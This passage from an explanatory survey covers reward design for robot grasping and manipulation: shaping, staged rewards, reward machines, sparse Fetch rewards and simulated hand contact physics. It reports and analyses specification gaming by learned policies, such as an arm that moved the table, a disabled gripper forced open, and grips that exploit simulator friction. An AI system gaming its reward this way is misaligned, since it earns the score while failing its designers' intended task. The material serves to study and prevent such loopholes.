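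The ideal potential of a state would be the best return obtainable from it, but a designer who knew that would already have solved most of the problem, so in practice people use rough estimates. In one test problem Klassen describes, a learner on a grid had to collect flags in a fixed order, and the potential estimated the number of steps remaining from the number of flags already collected. A designer could treat reaching, grasping and stacking in a similar way. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) still calls it a challenge to design potentials that lead efficiently to the best policy.

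Potential-based shaping also does not correct a faulty success predicate. If the main reward counts a flipped brick as a lifted one, flipping remains as good a policy as it was before shaping, because the method preserves the optimal policies of the original reward. Shaping would not identify the unsuitable grip either. If the potential depends only on the brick's height, all grips receive the same score, and the robot can tell them apart only by trying to stack from them.

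Popov and colleagues did not include a potential-based reward in their comparison, so it is unclear whether their robot would have learned to stack as reliably with one as it did with the complete reward.

### Stage weights in a reward from 2026

Designers still use rewards that the robot receives at every step. Grigorov, Darvish and Vijaykumar (2026), in *FOCUS*, trained simulated robots to work from colour and depth images, and they published the code of their hand-engineered rewards. In the task called Lift-Cube, the robot has to pick up a cube and bring it to a target position. The main terms are:

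| What the term rewards | Weight | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hand close to the cube | 10 | None |
| Fingers closing | 8 | Hand within 7 cm of the cube |
| Cube lifted | 15 | Cube above 4 cm |
| Cube higher up | 5 | Rises smoothly, with extra above 10 cm |
| Cube near the target | 16 | Fades in as the cube rises from 4 to 9 cm |
| Cube very near the target | 10 | Fades in as the cube rises from 4 to 9 cm |

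The robot receives the sum of these terms, whereas in the Lego study it received only the reward for the latest stage. For a cube 4 cm wide and a target 12 cm above the table, a robot that grips the cube without lifting it earns about 20 per step. It earns about 49 with the cube in the air 20 cm from the target, and about 66 with the cube at the target. The robot keeps the rewards for being close and closing its fingers when it lifts the cube, so there is no gap between stages as there was in the Lego study. The fading-in also prevents the robot from earning the target rewards by dragging the cube along the table.

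This works well for lifting because the robot is supposed to keep holding the cube. Grigorov and colleagues' Pick-and-Place task, in which the robot puts one block on another, is harder to reward this way because the robot must eventually let go. They added a reward of 3 for open fingers when the block is in position, but only if the robot has carried the block. They also added a smaller reward for starting to open the fingers while still holding it.

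Even so, holding on can earn more. A robot holding a 3 cm wide block in position 3.5 cm above the centre of the target block earns about 8.2 per step, leaving aside the overall weight of 10: 1 for being close, 2 for lifting, 2.7 for carrying the block to the target, 1 for hovering there and 1.5 for partly open fingers. Once the block no longer counts as grasped, most of these terms disappear, and a hand that stays beside it earns between 4 and 5.2, depending on how wide the fingers are open. In this example, letting go would reduce the robot's reward even if every placement succeeded, so getting better at placing the block would not change the result, unlike in the Lego study.

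The thresholds for open and closed fingers can also overlap. The code counts the block as grasped only if the fingers are less than 50% open, but it gives the reward for letting go if they are more than 40% open. Each finger can move 4 cm, so a block between 3.2 and 4 cm wide keeps the fingers between those limits. The robot could then collect the reward for letting go while still holding the block.

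These are calculations from the code, not observations of what the robots did. Grigorov and colleagues report a test success rate of 86% for Pick-and-Place, which would be evidence against the worry that the robot holds on rather than finishing, if their success test requires it to let go. Their experiments compared ways of training from images, not sets of reward weights. They do give some evidence that good reward weights are not enough. In Lift-Cube, the new training method reached 50% success during training in both of its runs, while policies that received exact positions from the simulator did so in one of two and policies trained from images alone did so in neither.

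### Making waiting expensive

Another way to get a robot to move on is to penalize it for as long as it stays in an early stage. *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* (Li, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) does this for a five-fingered hand. A *reward machine* divides a task into stages, each with its own reward formula, and has rules for switching between them. In the paper's version, a switch can also earn a reward or a penalty, and each stage permits only certain movements. For example, the hand can't move its fingers during the approach.

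The reward for each step of the approach is

$$r_{\text{appr}} = -e^{|d|} - \rho\,n_c$$

where $d$ is the distance to the place where the hand should grasp, $n_c$ is the number of contacts with the object, and $\rho$ sets the penalty for each contact. Even at zero distance and without any contact, the hand loses 1 per step. Hovering for 100 steps therefore costs it at least 100. When it arrives, it receives a bonus that Li and colleagues set higher than the maximum reward available in the approach stage.

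Their rule is safe here because the approach rewards are all negative, so the hand can only lose reward by waiting. The hand also can't collect the bonus repeatedly by backing away and returning, since the rules they describe never switch from grasping back to the approach. The rule would not be enough if waiting earned a positive reward. With 0.25 per step for holding a Lego brick, a single bonus of 0.3 would exceed the reward for one step but fall far short of the 22.5 from holding for 90 steps.

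Negative rewards create the opposite incentive, to end the episode early. If a genuine attempt at the grasp earns a total of −200 and knocking the object out of reach earns −50, the robot scores higher by knocking it away. Li and colleagues penalise a failed grasp, and penalise an object out of reach more heavily. Whether this removes the incentive depends on how large the penalties are compared with the negative reward the robot would accumulate by continuing.

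The switch to the grasping reward happens when the hand arrives, however long that takes. Foong and colleagues tried a cruder method with their four-fingered hand, training a single policy with one reward early in the episode and another later, based on elapsed time. The policy scored zero on three of their five tasks. They observed that it often attempted the second task without having learned a stable grasp, the opposite fault to that of the robot that did not stack.

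Li and colleagues compared their method with two published ones, one that rewards only the switches between stages and one that rewards only progress within each stage. They also trained their own reward machine with a second learning algorithm. They tested each on 1,000 randomly chosen simulated tasks. In tasks that involved picking up an object, success meant holding it steadily for five seconds.

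| Method | Success rate | Average length of an episode, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine, PPO algorithm | 95% | 273 |
| Rewards for switching stages only | 84% | 391 |
| Rewards within stages only | 71% | 462 |
| Reward machine, SAC algorithm | 61% | 479 |

The difference was largest in a task that required pressing an object. With rewards only within stages, the robot succeeded in 29% of trials and took 793 steps on average, compared with 96% and 167 steps for the reward machine with PPO. A robot that lingered in an early stage would produce results like these, although Li and colleagues do not describe its behaviour in detail.

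The comparison does not isolate the effect of the arrival bonus, because the reward machine also restricts the hand's movements and gives the policy different information at each stage, and Li and colleagues did not test bonuses of different sizes. The learning algorithm mattered even more than the rewards, since the same reward machine came first with PPO and last with SAC. After further training on a physical robot, the PPO version succeeded in 83.3% of 60 trials.

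## Rewards that check only where the object ends up

The designer of a staged reward has to balance the stages so that the robot moves from each one to the next. A simpler reward has no stages and depends only on whether the object has reached its target. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) argued for this simpler reward and contrasted it with the one in the Lego study, which has five complicated terms that the designer must weight carefully. With the simpler reward, a robot gets nothing for flipping a brick or holding on to it. The robot can also move the object by any means it finds, and in one reported case a robot did so by moving the table.

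### The reward in the Fetch tasks

Gym was OpenAI's free collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, added four tasks for a simulated Fetch arm, which has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In FetchReach, the arm only has to move its gripper to a point. The other three tasks involve an object:

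- **FetchPush.** The arm moves a box to a target on the table, with its fingers locked so that it cannot grasp.
- **FetchSlide.** The arm hits a puck, which has to slide to a target beyond its reach.
- **FetchPickAndPlace.** The arm grasps a box and takes it to a target on the table or in the air.

All three use the same sparse reward,

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \lVert x_t - g \rVert \le 5\text{ cm} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

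where $x_t$ is the position of the object and $g$ is the target. The robot acts 25 times a second and an episode normally has 50 steps, so it has two seconds and its undiscounted return lies between −50 and 0. The formula does not include the gripper, its contact with the object or the route the object takes.

A robot can even succeed by doing nothing if the box starts close enough to the target. According to *Push*, the Farama Foundation's current documentation, FetchPush places the box and target at random within the same 30 cm square, with the box at least 10 cm from the centre. An arm that never moved would therefore succeed in about 7% of episodes.

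### Learning from missed targets

A robot that never gets the box to its target receives −1 at every step, which is the usual problem with sparse rewards. *Hindsight experience replay* addresses this by reusing failed episodes. Suppose the target is 20 cm to the left and the robot knocks the box 10 cm to the right. The algorithm stores the original episode and a copy in which the target is where the box ended up. It recalculates the rewards in the copy, so the copy counts as a success. Because the policy receives the target as an input, training on many such copies teaches it to reach a range of targets, eventually including the ones it was given. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* describes this as pretending that the robot had wanted the result it got.

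Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried hindsight replay on a toy problem, flipping a row of bits one at a time to match a random pattern. The ordinary algorithm solved rows of at most 13 bits, but with hindsight replay it solved rows of 50.

Plappert and colleagues then trained the Fetch arm with DDPG, the algorithm that the Lego study had extended. They compared the sparse reward with a *dense* one, the negative of the distance between object and target, which changes as the object moves. On the three tasks with an object, hindsight replay with the sparse reward did best. Without hindsight replay, the robot usually learned more easily from the dense reward. They suggest that the sparse reward is simpler for the critic to predict, and that a dense reward biases the robot towards a particular strategy. In tasks with a simulated human-like hand, for instance, it may be better to grip an object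 properly before turning it, but the dense reward encourages the hand to turn it straight away.

Hindsight replay credits the robot with any change in the box's position, whatever caused it. If the arm dragged the table and the box moved with it, the relabeled copy of that episode would contain a success.

### The table that moved

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of cases, includes a one-sentence entry on this problem. An arm trained with hindsight experience replay was supposed to slide a block to a target on a table, but it got the block there by moving the table. The list cites a 2018 report by Chopra about FetchPush-v0, filed as issue 920 in Gym's GitHub repository. The entry does not specify how the arm moved the table, how far the table moved, or how many policies learned to do this.

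FetchPush is a pushing task, so this was not a failed grasp. It bears on grasping because FetchPickAndPlace uses the same reward.

Two faults could produce this behaviour. One is in the simulator. A heavy or bolted table doesn't move when a robot arm leans on it, and if the designers wanted a table like that, they simulated the wrong one. They could anchor the simulated table to the floor and leave the reward unchanged.

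The other possible fault is in the reward, which compares the block's position with a point in the room, not a spot on the table top. If the block has to go 10 cm to the left, dragging the whole table 10 cm to the left satisfies the formula, although the block has not moved across the table. Measuring both positions relative to the table would remove this loophole, because dragging the table would then leave the distance unchanged. A sharp enough jerk might still pull the table partway out from under the block. A penalty for moving the table would cover both cases, but a designer would include one only if they had considered that the table might move.

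Running the policy on a physical robot would distinguish the two faults. If the real table can't move, the policy depends on an error in the simulation and will fail. If the real table slides easily, the block will reach the target, and the problem is that the reward doesn't penalize moving the table. The distinction matters in practice because Andrychowicz and colleagues ran policies trained entirely in simulation on a physical Fetch arm.

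A simulator fault seems more likely here, because the task description treats the table as a fixed surface to push things across. It is unclear whether anyone fixed it. OpenAI's change list for Gym, which it kept until December 2020, includes a fix that made FetchSlide solvable, but there is nothing about a moving table there or in the Farama Foundation's version history for FetchPush. The reward is unchanged, with the same 5 cm tolerance.

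### What the same reward allows in pick-and-place

The Farama Foundation's *Fetch*, an overview of the four tasks, describes FetchPickAndPlace as picking up a box with the gripper. *LaGEA* (2025), which uses language to guide robot training, gives the task the instruction "Pick up the box" but keeps the standard sparse reward, which doesn't check whether the gripper picked up the box.

If the target is on the table, pushing the box there earns the same reward as lifting it there. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (2021) reports that policies trained on this task usually mix grasping, slipping and rolling, but it doesn't report how often each occurs.

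The 5 cm tolerance extends this to some targets in the air. If the target is 3 cm higher than the centre of a box resting on the table, the box counts as delivered without being lifted, as long as it is within 4 cm of the target horizontally ($3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$).

Higher targets are harder to reach without a grasp. The robot could throw the box, but this is a poor strategy because the reward depends on the box's position at every step. A box that rises to 5 cm above the target and falls back is within range for about 0.29 seconds, or seven steps, and gives a return of about −43. A box that the gripper carries there in 20 steps and keeps there gives −20. However, balancing the box on top of closed fingers would earn as much as a firm grip, and so would a grip that holds only because the simulator models finger contact incorrectly.

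The mix of targets also affects what the robot learns. Andrychowicz and colleagues first put every target in the air, and they could not train any successful policy until they started half the episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that they did not need to start any episodes this way if some targets were on the table. They do not explain why, but presumably the robot could push the box to those targets, and so learned how the box moves before it had to lift it.

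This makes the success rate harder to interpret. If half the targets were on the table, a policy that could only push would succeed in about half the trials without lifting the box. Reporting separate success rates for table targets and air targets would reveal the problem.

### A disabled gripper that came open

A designer can lock the gripper's fingers, as in FetchPush, to rule out a method that the reward would allow. This works only if the robot cannot undo the lock.

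*Specification Gaming Examples* also lists a robot arm whose gripper the researchers had deliberately disabled. The arm forced the gripper open by hitting a box. The case comes from a 2015 paper by Ecarlat and colleagues, and Lehman and colleagues retold it in their 2018 collection of surprising results from digital evolution.

Ecarlat and colleagues used evolutionary search, not reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm tests many controllers, keeps those that do well by some measure, makes random changes to copies of them and tests the copies. The aim was to find a wide variety of ways to manipulate objects, so the algorithm could keep a controller because it did something new. No policy learned step by step from a reward for grasping, so the case is not evidence about discounting or hindsight replay.

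Both methods select behaviour by its measured results, without any information about which movements the researchers believed they had ruled out. A gripper that has been knocked open can move a box to places where a closed one cannot push it, so knocking the gripper open would also be worth learning under a position reward. Dharna and colleagues, who present their collection as a sequel to the one by Lehman and colleagues, argue that such surprises are a general feature of complex learning systems, not just of evolution.

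### Changing the path with distance weights

Designers can also influence the robot's method through the reward itself, as Nagpal, Unni Krishnan and Yu (2020) did with FetchPickAndPlace in *Reward Engineering for Object Pick and Place Training*. They had noticed that under the default reward the gripper tended to press down on the table when the box or the target was on its surface. The default reward depends only on the object's position, so it does not penalize this pressing.

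They added penalties for the distance between the gripper and the target, calculated separately for the two horizontal directions, $x$ and $y$, and for height, $z$. One version gave the most weight to height. Another used all three directions with weights of 10, 5 and 1. The last replaced distances with a constant penalty for each coordinate that did not yet match the target's. They hoped this would produce a "Manhattan" path, which follows one direction at a time, like a route along city blocks.

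| Added penalty | Epochs until training levelled off |
|---|---|
| None (default reward) | About 650 |
| Distance, with height weighted most | About 500 |
| Distance in $x$, $y$ and $z$, weighted 10, 5 and 1 | About 400 |
| Constant penalty of 5, 2.5 and 1 for $x$, $y$ and $z$ | About 700 |

An epoch is a fixed batch of training episodes. The best weights cut training time by nearly 40%, while the constant penalties lengthened it slightly. Nagpal and colleagues report only one approximate figure for each reward and no repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

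The changes in the path are easier to see. With the constant penalties, the gripper matched the target's $x$ coordinate, which had the largest penalty, after about 12 frames, compared with about 20 under the other rewards. It then matched the remaining coordinates one at a time, although the paper is inconsistent about their order. Under the other three rewards, all the coordinates changed together and the gripper took a more direct route. Giving height the most weight also made the gripper stop slightly away from the position the other policies reached, which Nagpal and colleagues attribute to the robot having learned to avoid the table.

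They found workable weights by trial and error. The distance penalties on all three axes were too small at first and worked best when made ten times larger. The constant penalties were too large and had to be divided by ten. Before that, the robot avoided moving vertically because leaving the right position on the other axes was penalized so heavily, so it explored very little.

The new penalties also carry a risk because they depend on the gripper's position, not the box's, so the robot can avoid them by moving an empty gripper to the target. With the constant penalties in the table and the standard −1 for an undelivered box, an empty gripper waiting at the target loses 1 per step, while one that is away fetching the box loses up to 9.5. Fetching the box is still worthwhile for a quick robot, because it loses nothing once both gripper and box are at the target. But a policy that is still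 slow and clumsy might do better by leaving the box where it is. Nagpal and colleagues do not report that behaviour, and they did obtain the path they wanted.

### Walls and edges as tools

Designers sometimes want a robot to use its surroundings to move an object. People often pick up a playing card by sliding it to the edge of the table and gripping the part that sticks out. Zhou and Held's robot similarly tipped a flat box up against the wall of its bin to grasp it. A reward for keeping the box still until the fingers closed would have prevented the only grasp available.

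In physical terms, the moved table is not very different, since there too the robot used something other than its fingers to get an object where it was supposed to go. Zhou and Held had supplied the wall for the robot to use, whereas in FetchPush the table was meant to be part of the background. The same motion can be right for one task and wrong for another:

| Motion | A solution if the task is to | A failure if the task is to |
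|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box to its target | Get the box there | Show that the robot can grasp |
| Tipping a box against a wall | Pick up a flat box from a bin | Pick up the same box from an open table |
| Moving the table | Bring the box to a point in the room | Slide the box across the table |
| Forcing a disabled gripper open | Keep working with a damaged gripper | Find out what the arm can do without one |

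Krakovna and colleagues note in an essay for Google DeepMind (2020) that researchers developing a learning algorithm want it to achieve whatever objective it is given, so finding a loophole can be a sign that the algorithm works well. OpenAI released the Fetch tasks largely for this kind of research. By that standard, an arm that learns to move the table has done well, because it found a way to raise its score even though the reward was −1 almost everywhere. Someone who wants to use the trained arm in a workshop would consider the same policy a failure.

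It helps such a user to test the policy without the suspected aid. Without the bin's walls, Zhou and Held's robot would presumably lose its method of picking up the flat box, which is acceptable if the robot will always work at bins. If an arm can no longer deliver blocks once the table is bolted down, it has not learned to push them.

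## Simulated robot hands: unnatural grasps and faulty contact physics

The arm that moved the table probably exploited a mistake in the simulator. Simulators also get the contact between fingers and objects slightly wrong. This matters most for robot hands with many fingers, because they can lift an object in many ways. Some of these look bizarre, and others work only in simulation.

### Many ways to touch an object

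A two-fingered gripper can only open and close, but the simulated Adroit hand, used in two of the studies below, has 24 independent joints, including two in the wrist. Its five fingertips can touch an object in 26 different combinations of two or more, not counting differences in where each finger touches or how far it bends. The hand can also use its palm or the backs of its fingers. If the reward measures only the object's height, all grasps that lift it to the same height earn the same reward.

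People rule out most unnatural grasps without noticing. Someone who wants a robot to pick up a hammer doesn't think to exclude a grip between two knuckles, so the reward allows it.

### Forces from overlapping bodies

A real finger presses on the surface of a hard object and stops there. Physics simulators usually let the two overlap slightly and then compute a force that pushes them apart. The simplest rule treats the overlap like a compressed spring,

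$$f = k\,d$$

where $d$ is the depth of the overlap and $k$ is the stiffness. Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Reality Gap*, a study from ByteDance's research group Seed, use this rule to simulate 600 touch sensors on the fingertips of a five-fingered hand. For each sensor that lies inside the object, their program finds the nearest point on the object's surface and multiplies the distance by $k$. The rubber on the real fingertips compresses almost in proportion to the force at ordinary pressures, so the rule works well for shallow overlaps.

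Contact with thin objects is harder to simulate. Suppose a fingertip sinks 1.5 mm into a card 2 mm thick. The nearest surface is now the far side, 0.5 mm away, so if force is proportional to the distance to the nearest surface, the simulator applies a third of the force it should. If it also takes the direction of the force from the nearest surface, it pushes the finger out through the back of the card. *Dexterous Manipulation Transfer via Progressive Kinematic-Dynamic Alignment* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that simulated hands were more likely to penetrate thin or slender objects and succeeded less often with them.

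Fast movements in simulation can create forces that would not exist in reality. Bai and colleagues ran their simulation at 120 steps per second, so a fingertip moving at 1 metre per second travels more than 8 mm between steps. Unless the simulator guards against it, the finger can be well inside an object before contact is detected. The spring rule then produces the force for an 8 mm compression, which may fling the object upwards and increase any reward based on height.

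Friction is a less dramatic problem. A fingertip pressing with force $N$ can resist a sideways force of at most $\mu N$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. Two fingers pinching an object of mass $m$ from opposite sides can hold it up only if

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For an object weighing 500 g, this gives:

| Coefficient of friction | Force needed from each finger |
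|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 N |
| 1.0 | 2.5 N |
| 0.5 | 4.9 N |
| 0.3 | 8.2 N |

A policy trained only with a friction coefficient of 1.5 gains nothing by squeezing much harder than 1.6 N, so it would drop a real object with a coefficient of 0.5. The policy does lift the object in simulation, so neither the reward nor the success rate reveals the problem. Dong and colleagues name unrealistic friction as the typical simulator feature that policies exploit, but they do not describe a particular case or measure how often it happens.

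The usual remedy is *domain randomization*, or changing the simulation's physical properties from one episode to the next. *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the friction of objects between 0.3 and 1.5 before moving its policies to real hands. A grasp needs five times as much force at the lower end as at the upper end, so a light pinch no longer reliably earns a reward.

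### Odd grips on a hammer and a ball

By 2017, researchers had taught a human-like robot hand simple skills such as twirling a cylinder, but it was unclear whether reinforcement learning could handle more complex tasks such as using a tool. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) gave the simulated Adroit hand four tasks: carrying a ball to a target, driving a nail with a hammer, unlatching and opening a door, and turning a pen in its fingers to match a target orientation.

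They first tried a sparse reward for completing the task. Random movement completed only the pen task, so the hand learned nothing on the other three. They then wrote shaped rewards by hand. DDPG, the algorithm behind the Lego study, failed despite a lot of tuning. Natural policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly in small, controlled steps, succeeded on all four tasks.

The resulting movements were often strange. Rajeswaran and colleagues show the hand picking up the ball with what they call a socially unacceptable finger position. The hand also gripped the hammer unnaturally and used its wrist oddly to unlatch the door. They give no count of such behaviours and admit that naturalness is hard to measure.

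These policies completed their tasks, so most of this is not reward hacking. An unnatural grip on the hammer is harmless if the only goal is to drive the nail. But Rajeswaran and colleagues hoped to train real hands eventually, and erratic movements are a serious fault there. The ball-carrying policy also performed poorly when they changed the ball's size or mass, which suggests that its grip depended on details of the one ball it had trained on.

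They blame the way human knowledge was built into the training. People know how to use a hammer, but turning that knowledge into a formula is difficult.

### What human demonstrations changed

Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore collected 25 demonstrations of each task. For three of the tasks, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset and a sensor glove controlled the simulated hand. The pen was too difficult to handle without a sense of touch, so they collected those demonstrations from a policy that had trained for a long time on a shaped reward.

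The new policy first learned to copy the demonstrated actions. Copying alone usually failed. The hand could often pick up the hammer, for example, but seldom swung it near the nail. Training then continued by reinforcement learning with the sparse reward, plus an extra term that favoured the demonstrated actions. Part of this term's weight shrank by 5% each round, to about 8% of its original value after 50 rounds. The demonstrations could therefore guide the hand early on without limiting it to what the demonstrator could do.

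The table gives the hours of practice that a single robot would have needed to reach a 90% success rate:

| Task | Sparse reward | Shaped reward | Sparse reward with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a ball | Never | 98 | 5.8 |
| Use a hammer | Never | 50 | 6.1 |
| Open a door | Never | 16.2 | 4.7 |
| Turn a pen | 322 | 96 | 3.3 |

Demonstrations cut practice time by a factor of about 17 for the ball, 8 for the hammer and 3.5 for the door. The paper's text gives a factor of almost 30 for the ball, but its figures support that ratio only for the pen. The pen ratio doesn't count the practice that the demonstrating policy needed.

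With demonstrations, the hand also moved more like a human hand and coped better with balls of different sizes and masses. When Rajeswaran and colleagues also varied the ball during training, the policy trained with demonstrations became even more robust. The policy trained with the shaped reward failed to learn in the time it had needed to learn with a single ball.

This comparison changed both the reward and the demonstrations, so it cannot show whether the shaped rewards caused the strange grips. A hand that learned without demonstrations might have found strange grips with any reward. The pen policy that learned from the sparse reward alone could have provided some evidence, but Rajeswaran and colleagues do not describe how it moved.

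Bai and colleagues later confirmed that copying human finger movements is not enough. A system that transferred these movements to a robot hand without reinforcement learning reproduced the intended action in only 7.5% of 40 simulated tasks, and objects tended to slip down after the hand lifted them. Their own method, which starts from a similar transfer and then learns corrections, succeeded in 77.5%.

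### Extra terms and the shortcuts they close

Designers can also write their objections to bad grasps into the reward. Each of the common additions blocks some shortcuts and leaves others open:

| Addition to the reward | Shortcut it can block | Shortcut it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for overlap | Sinking the fingers into the object | Relying on unrealistic friction |
| Penalty for the object's speed | Throwing or knocking it upwards | Tipping it slowly |
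| Lift reward only while the thumb and another finger touch | Raising it without touching it | Tipping it with both fingers resting on it |
| Reward for matching human fingertip positions | Strange hand postures | A natural posture with a weak grip |
| Grasp-quality score | Touching without holding | Exploiting errors in simulated contact |

An overlap penalty usually needs a tolerance, because the simulator may need a slight overlap to produce any contact force. For an overlap of depth $d$ and a tolerance $d_0$, a designer can subtract $w\max(0,\,d-d_0)$ from the reward, where $w$ is the weight. Guo and colleagues limit one benefit of overlap by counting at most 1 newton per fingertip in their contact reward, so a larger force, real or false, adds nothing to that term.

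Speed penalties can be small compared with the reward for lifting. The reward used by Guo and colleagues gives up to 8 per step for lifting an object at least 3 cm and subtracts 0.25 per step for each metre per second of speed. An object thrown 10 cm into the air stays above 3 cm for about a quarter of a second, or seven steps, so the throw would gain about 56 for height and lose only about 1 for speed. Dropping the object subtracts another 10 and ends the episode, but the throw still scores higher than doing nothing. The main deterrent to throwing is the larger reward for holding the object up, which is 240 for a full second.

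A large speed penalty causes the opposite problem. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, some policies learned to keep the robot's fingers off the cube.

### A complete reward with a thumb condition

Bai and colleagues published all the parts of a reward that combines several of these ideas. Their system takes a video of a person handling an object and works out where each fingertip touched it. The robot hand then learns to pick the object up with this reward:

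$$r = 10\,r_{\text{approach}} + 10\,C\,r_{\text{grasp}} + 20\,T\,r_{\text{lift}}$$

$C$ and $T$ each equal 0 or 1. $C$ is 1 when every fingertip in use is within 6 cm of its contact point. $T$ is 1 when the thumb and at least one other finger are within 2 mm of the object's surface, which the program counts as touching.

The approach term is

$$r_{\text{approach}} = \max\Bigl(d_{\text{best}} - \sum_i d_i,\ 0\Bigr)$$

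where $d_i$ is the distance from fingertip $i$ to its contact point and $d_{\text{best}}$ is the smallest total distance so far. The hand earns this reward only by getting closer than ever before, so it gains nothing by hovering or by backing away and returning.

The grasp term is

$$r_{\text{grasp}} = \beta_{\text{con}}\,n + \beta_{\text{sim}}\cos(q,\,q_{\text{human}})$$

where $n$ is the number of fingertips touching the object. The cosine compares the hand's joint angles, $q$, with those worked out from the video, $q_{\text{human}}$, and reaches 1 when the two sets are in the same proportions. It also guides any fingers that the person did not use. The two $\beta$s are weights.

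The lift term depends on the height $h$ of the object above its starting position, in metres:

$$r_{\text{lift}} = \begin{cases} \min(2,\ 100h) & \text{if } h \le 0.02 \\ 15 - \min(5,\ 10\theta) - \min(5,\ 50e) & \text{if } h > 0.02 \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta$ is the error in the object's orientation and $e$ is the object's distance from the target position, which is 10 cm from the starting position. The examples show the reward per step for lifting, after multiplying by 20, and assume the target is directly above the starting position.

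| Situation | Reward from the lift term |
|---|---|
| Object in the air, thumb not touching it | 0 |
| Thumb and finger touching, object raised 1 cm | 20 |
| Thumb and finger touching, object raised 3 cm without turning | 230 |
| Thumb and finger touching, object at the target | 300 |

The thumb condition rules out 11 of the 26 fingertip combinations and any reward for an object that has flown out of the hand, but a hand can still meet it by touching the object without holding it. For example, a bottle 20 cm long and 6 cm wide might be lying on its side. If $h$ is the height of the bottle's centre, standing the bottle upright raises $h$ by 7 cm. A hand with its thumb and one finger resting on the upright bottle would earn 100 per step, even with the largest deductions for orientation and position. Lifting the bottle properly by 2 cm would earn only 40.

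The reward for carrying the bottle to its target is still three times the reward for tipping it, and Bai and colleagues report no tipping. Tipping would also fail their test for a successful grasp, which requires the hand to hold the object within 5 cm of the target position. They report a grasping success rate of 80% with the Adroit hand on the 40 tasks.

They justify the thumb condition by saying that a stable grasp needs a second finger to balance the thumb. They do not present it as a defence against reward hacking, and they did not test the reward without it. They did test a limit that kept the wrist near its starting pose while the fingers explored. Without that limit, the hand overshot the object and the overall success rate fell from 77.5% to 37.5%. Restricting the hand's movement may therefore matter as much as refining the reward.

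### Measuring the grip or copying the fingers

The contact count $n$ in the grasp term is an easily computed substitute for a grasp-quality score. Bai and colleagues reward more contacts because these tend to improve force closure. But three fingertips on the same side of a box count as three contacts even though they cannot hold it.

A proper score measures how well the grip resists a push or twist in its weakest direction. One common version limits how hard the fingers can press and finds the smallest push or twist that would overcome them. If two pointed fingertips pinch an object from opposite sides, the object can still spin around the line between them, so the score is zero however hard the fingers squeeze. Such scores take more computation than counting contacts, and they use the simulator's friction and contact positions, so the simulator's errors affect them too.

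Kumar, Hermans and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual Reinforcement Learning of Visuo-tactile Multi-fingered Grasping Policies*, put human movements into the reward instead. They filmed people grasping objects, scaled the movements to fit a four-fingered robot hand, and rewarded the robot according to

$$r_{\text{hand}} = \exp\Bigl(-w\sum_{i=1}^{4}\lVert q_i - \hat q_i\rVert\Bigr)$$

where $q_i$ is the position of a robot fingertip, $\hat q_i$ is the matching human position, and $w$ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. The term equals 1 when all four fingertips match exactly.

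The demonstration served mainly to narrow the search, since the hand had 16 joints and many useless ways to move them. Without it, the hand grasped fewer objects in simulation. Changing the demonstration also changed the style of the grip, so the designers could specify a pinch with the thumb and index finger. Grips with two fingers succeeded less often than those with three or four.

In the same study, Kumar and colleagues describe the lift term as a reward for lifting the object once the robot has grasped it, but the formula checks only that the object is above its starting height. It doesn't require a minimum height or any contact, so the robot could earn the reward by tipping the object.

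Their trials on a real hand were stricter, requiring the object to stay off the table for at least five seconds. The policy succeeded in 22 of 25 attempts, compared with 23 for their hand-programmed controller. When they added larger errors to the object's estimated position, the policy succeeded 14 times and the controller 12. The policy could hardly have achieved these results by tipping objects or using false contact forces.

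### Catching objects in an upturned hand

Changing the training task can remove some shortcuts without a new penalty for each one. Dong and colleagues argue that training on a tabletop encourages reward hacking. The hand has to approach the object, turn its palm and close its fingers, and the policy may learn a precarious two-finger pinch that works only with the simulator's friction. They instead fixed the simulated hand palm up and dropped objects into it, so the policy had to catch and steady each one.

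The objects varied in mass, size, shape, friction and starting orientation. Dong and colleagues argue that gravity brings each object into the palm, so the fingers naturally close around it at many points. The policy also needs less training because it doesn't have to find the object first.

The robot received a command between 0 and 1 for how firmly to grip. One reward term was highest when the force at the fingertips matched the command, and another when the torque in the finger joints did. Dong and colleagues trained policies with each term alone and with both, and compared the contact forces (the paper gives no units):

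| Reward terms | Range of contact force |
|---|---|
| Fingertip force and joint torque | 44.5 to 93.9 |
| Fingertip force only | 37.3 to 70.0 |
| Joint torque only | 38.5 to 47.1 |

The designers measured joint torque as a sign of a firm grip, but with the torque term alone, the hand apparently learned to tense its joints without applying much force to the object. Adding a direct measure of fingertip force largely corrected this.

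The policy worked on a real five-fingered hand without further training. Its grip tightened roughly in proportion to the command, and it held irregular objects it had not been trained on. However, Dong and colleagues do not report how often its grasps succeeded.

They also do not compare catching with tabletop training, so their claim that catching suppresses reward hacking is untested. Other parts of their method could explain the natural-looking grips. They randomized friction, which discourages weak pinches, and they penalized the four fingers for bending by different amounts, to make the hand move more like a human one. A fair test would train two policies with the same reward and randomization, one by catching and one at a table, and compare them on the real hand.

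Catching may also introduce a shortcut. An upturned palm can support an object with little help from the fingers, so keeping the object there is weak evidence of a secure grip. The force rewards reduce this concern, since they are given for pressing with the fingers. But the policy still hasn't learned to approach an object on a table and lift it, which most grasping robots need to do.

### Pulling on a held object

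Measuring something the reward did not include helps show whether a grip is secure. Guo and colleagues did this in a study where an evolutionary algorithm proposed robot hands with up to five finger-like appendages and 25 joints. Each design learned its own policy by reinforcement learning. In the picking task, the hand hung above a table and practised on 16 objects.

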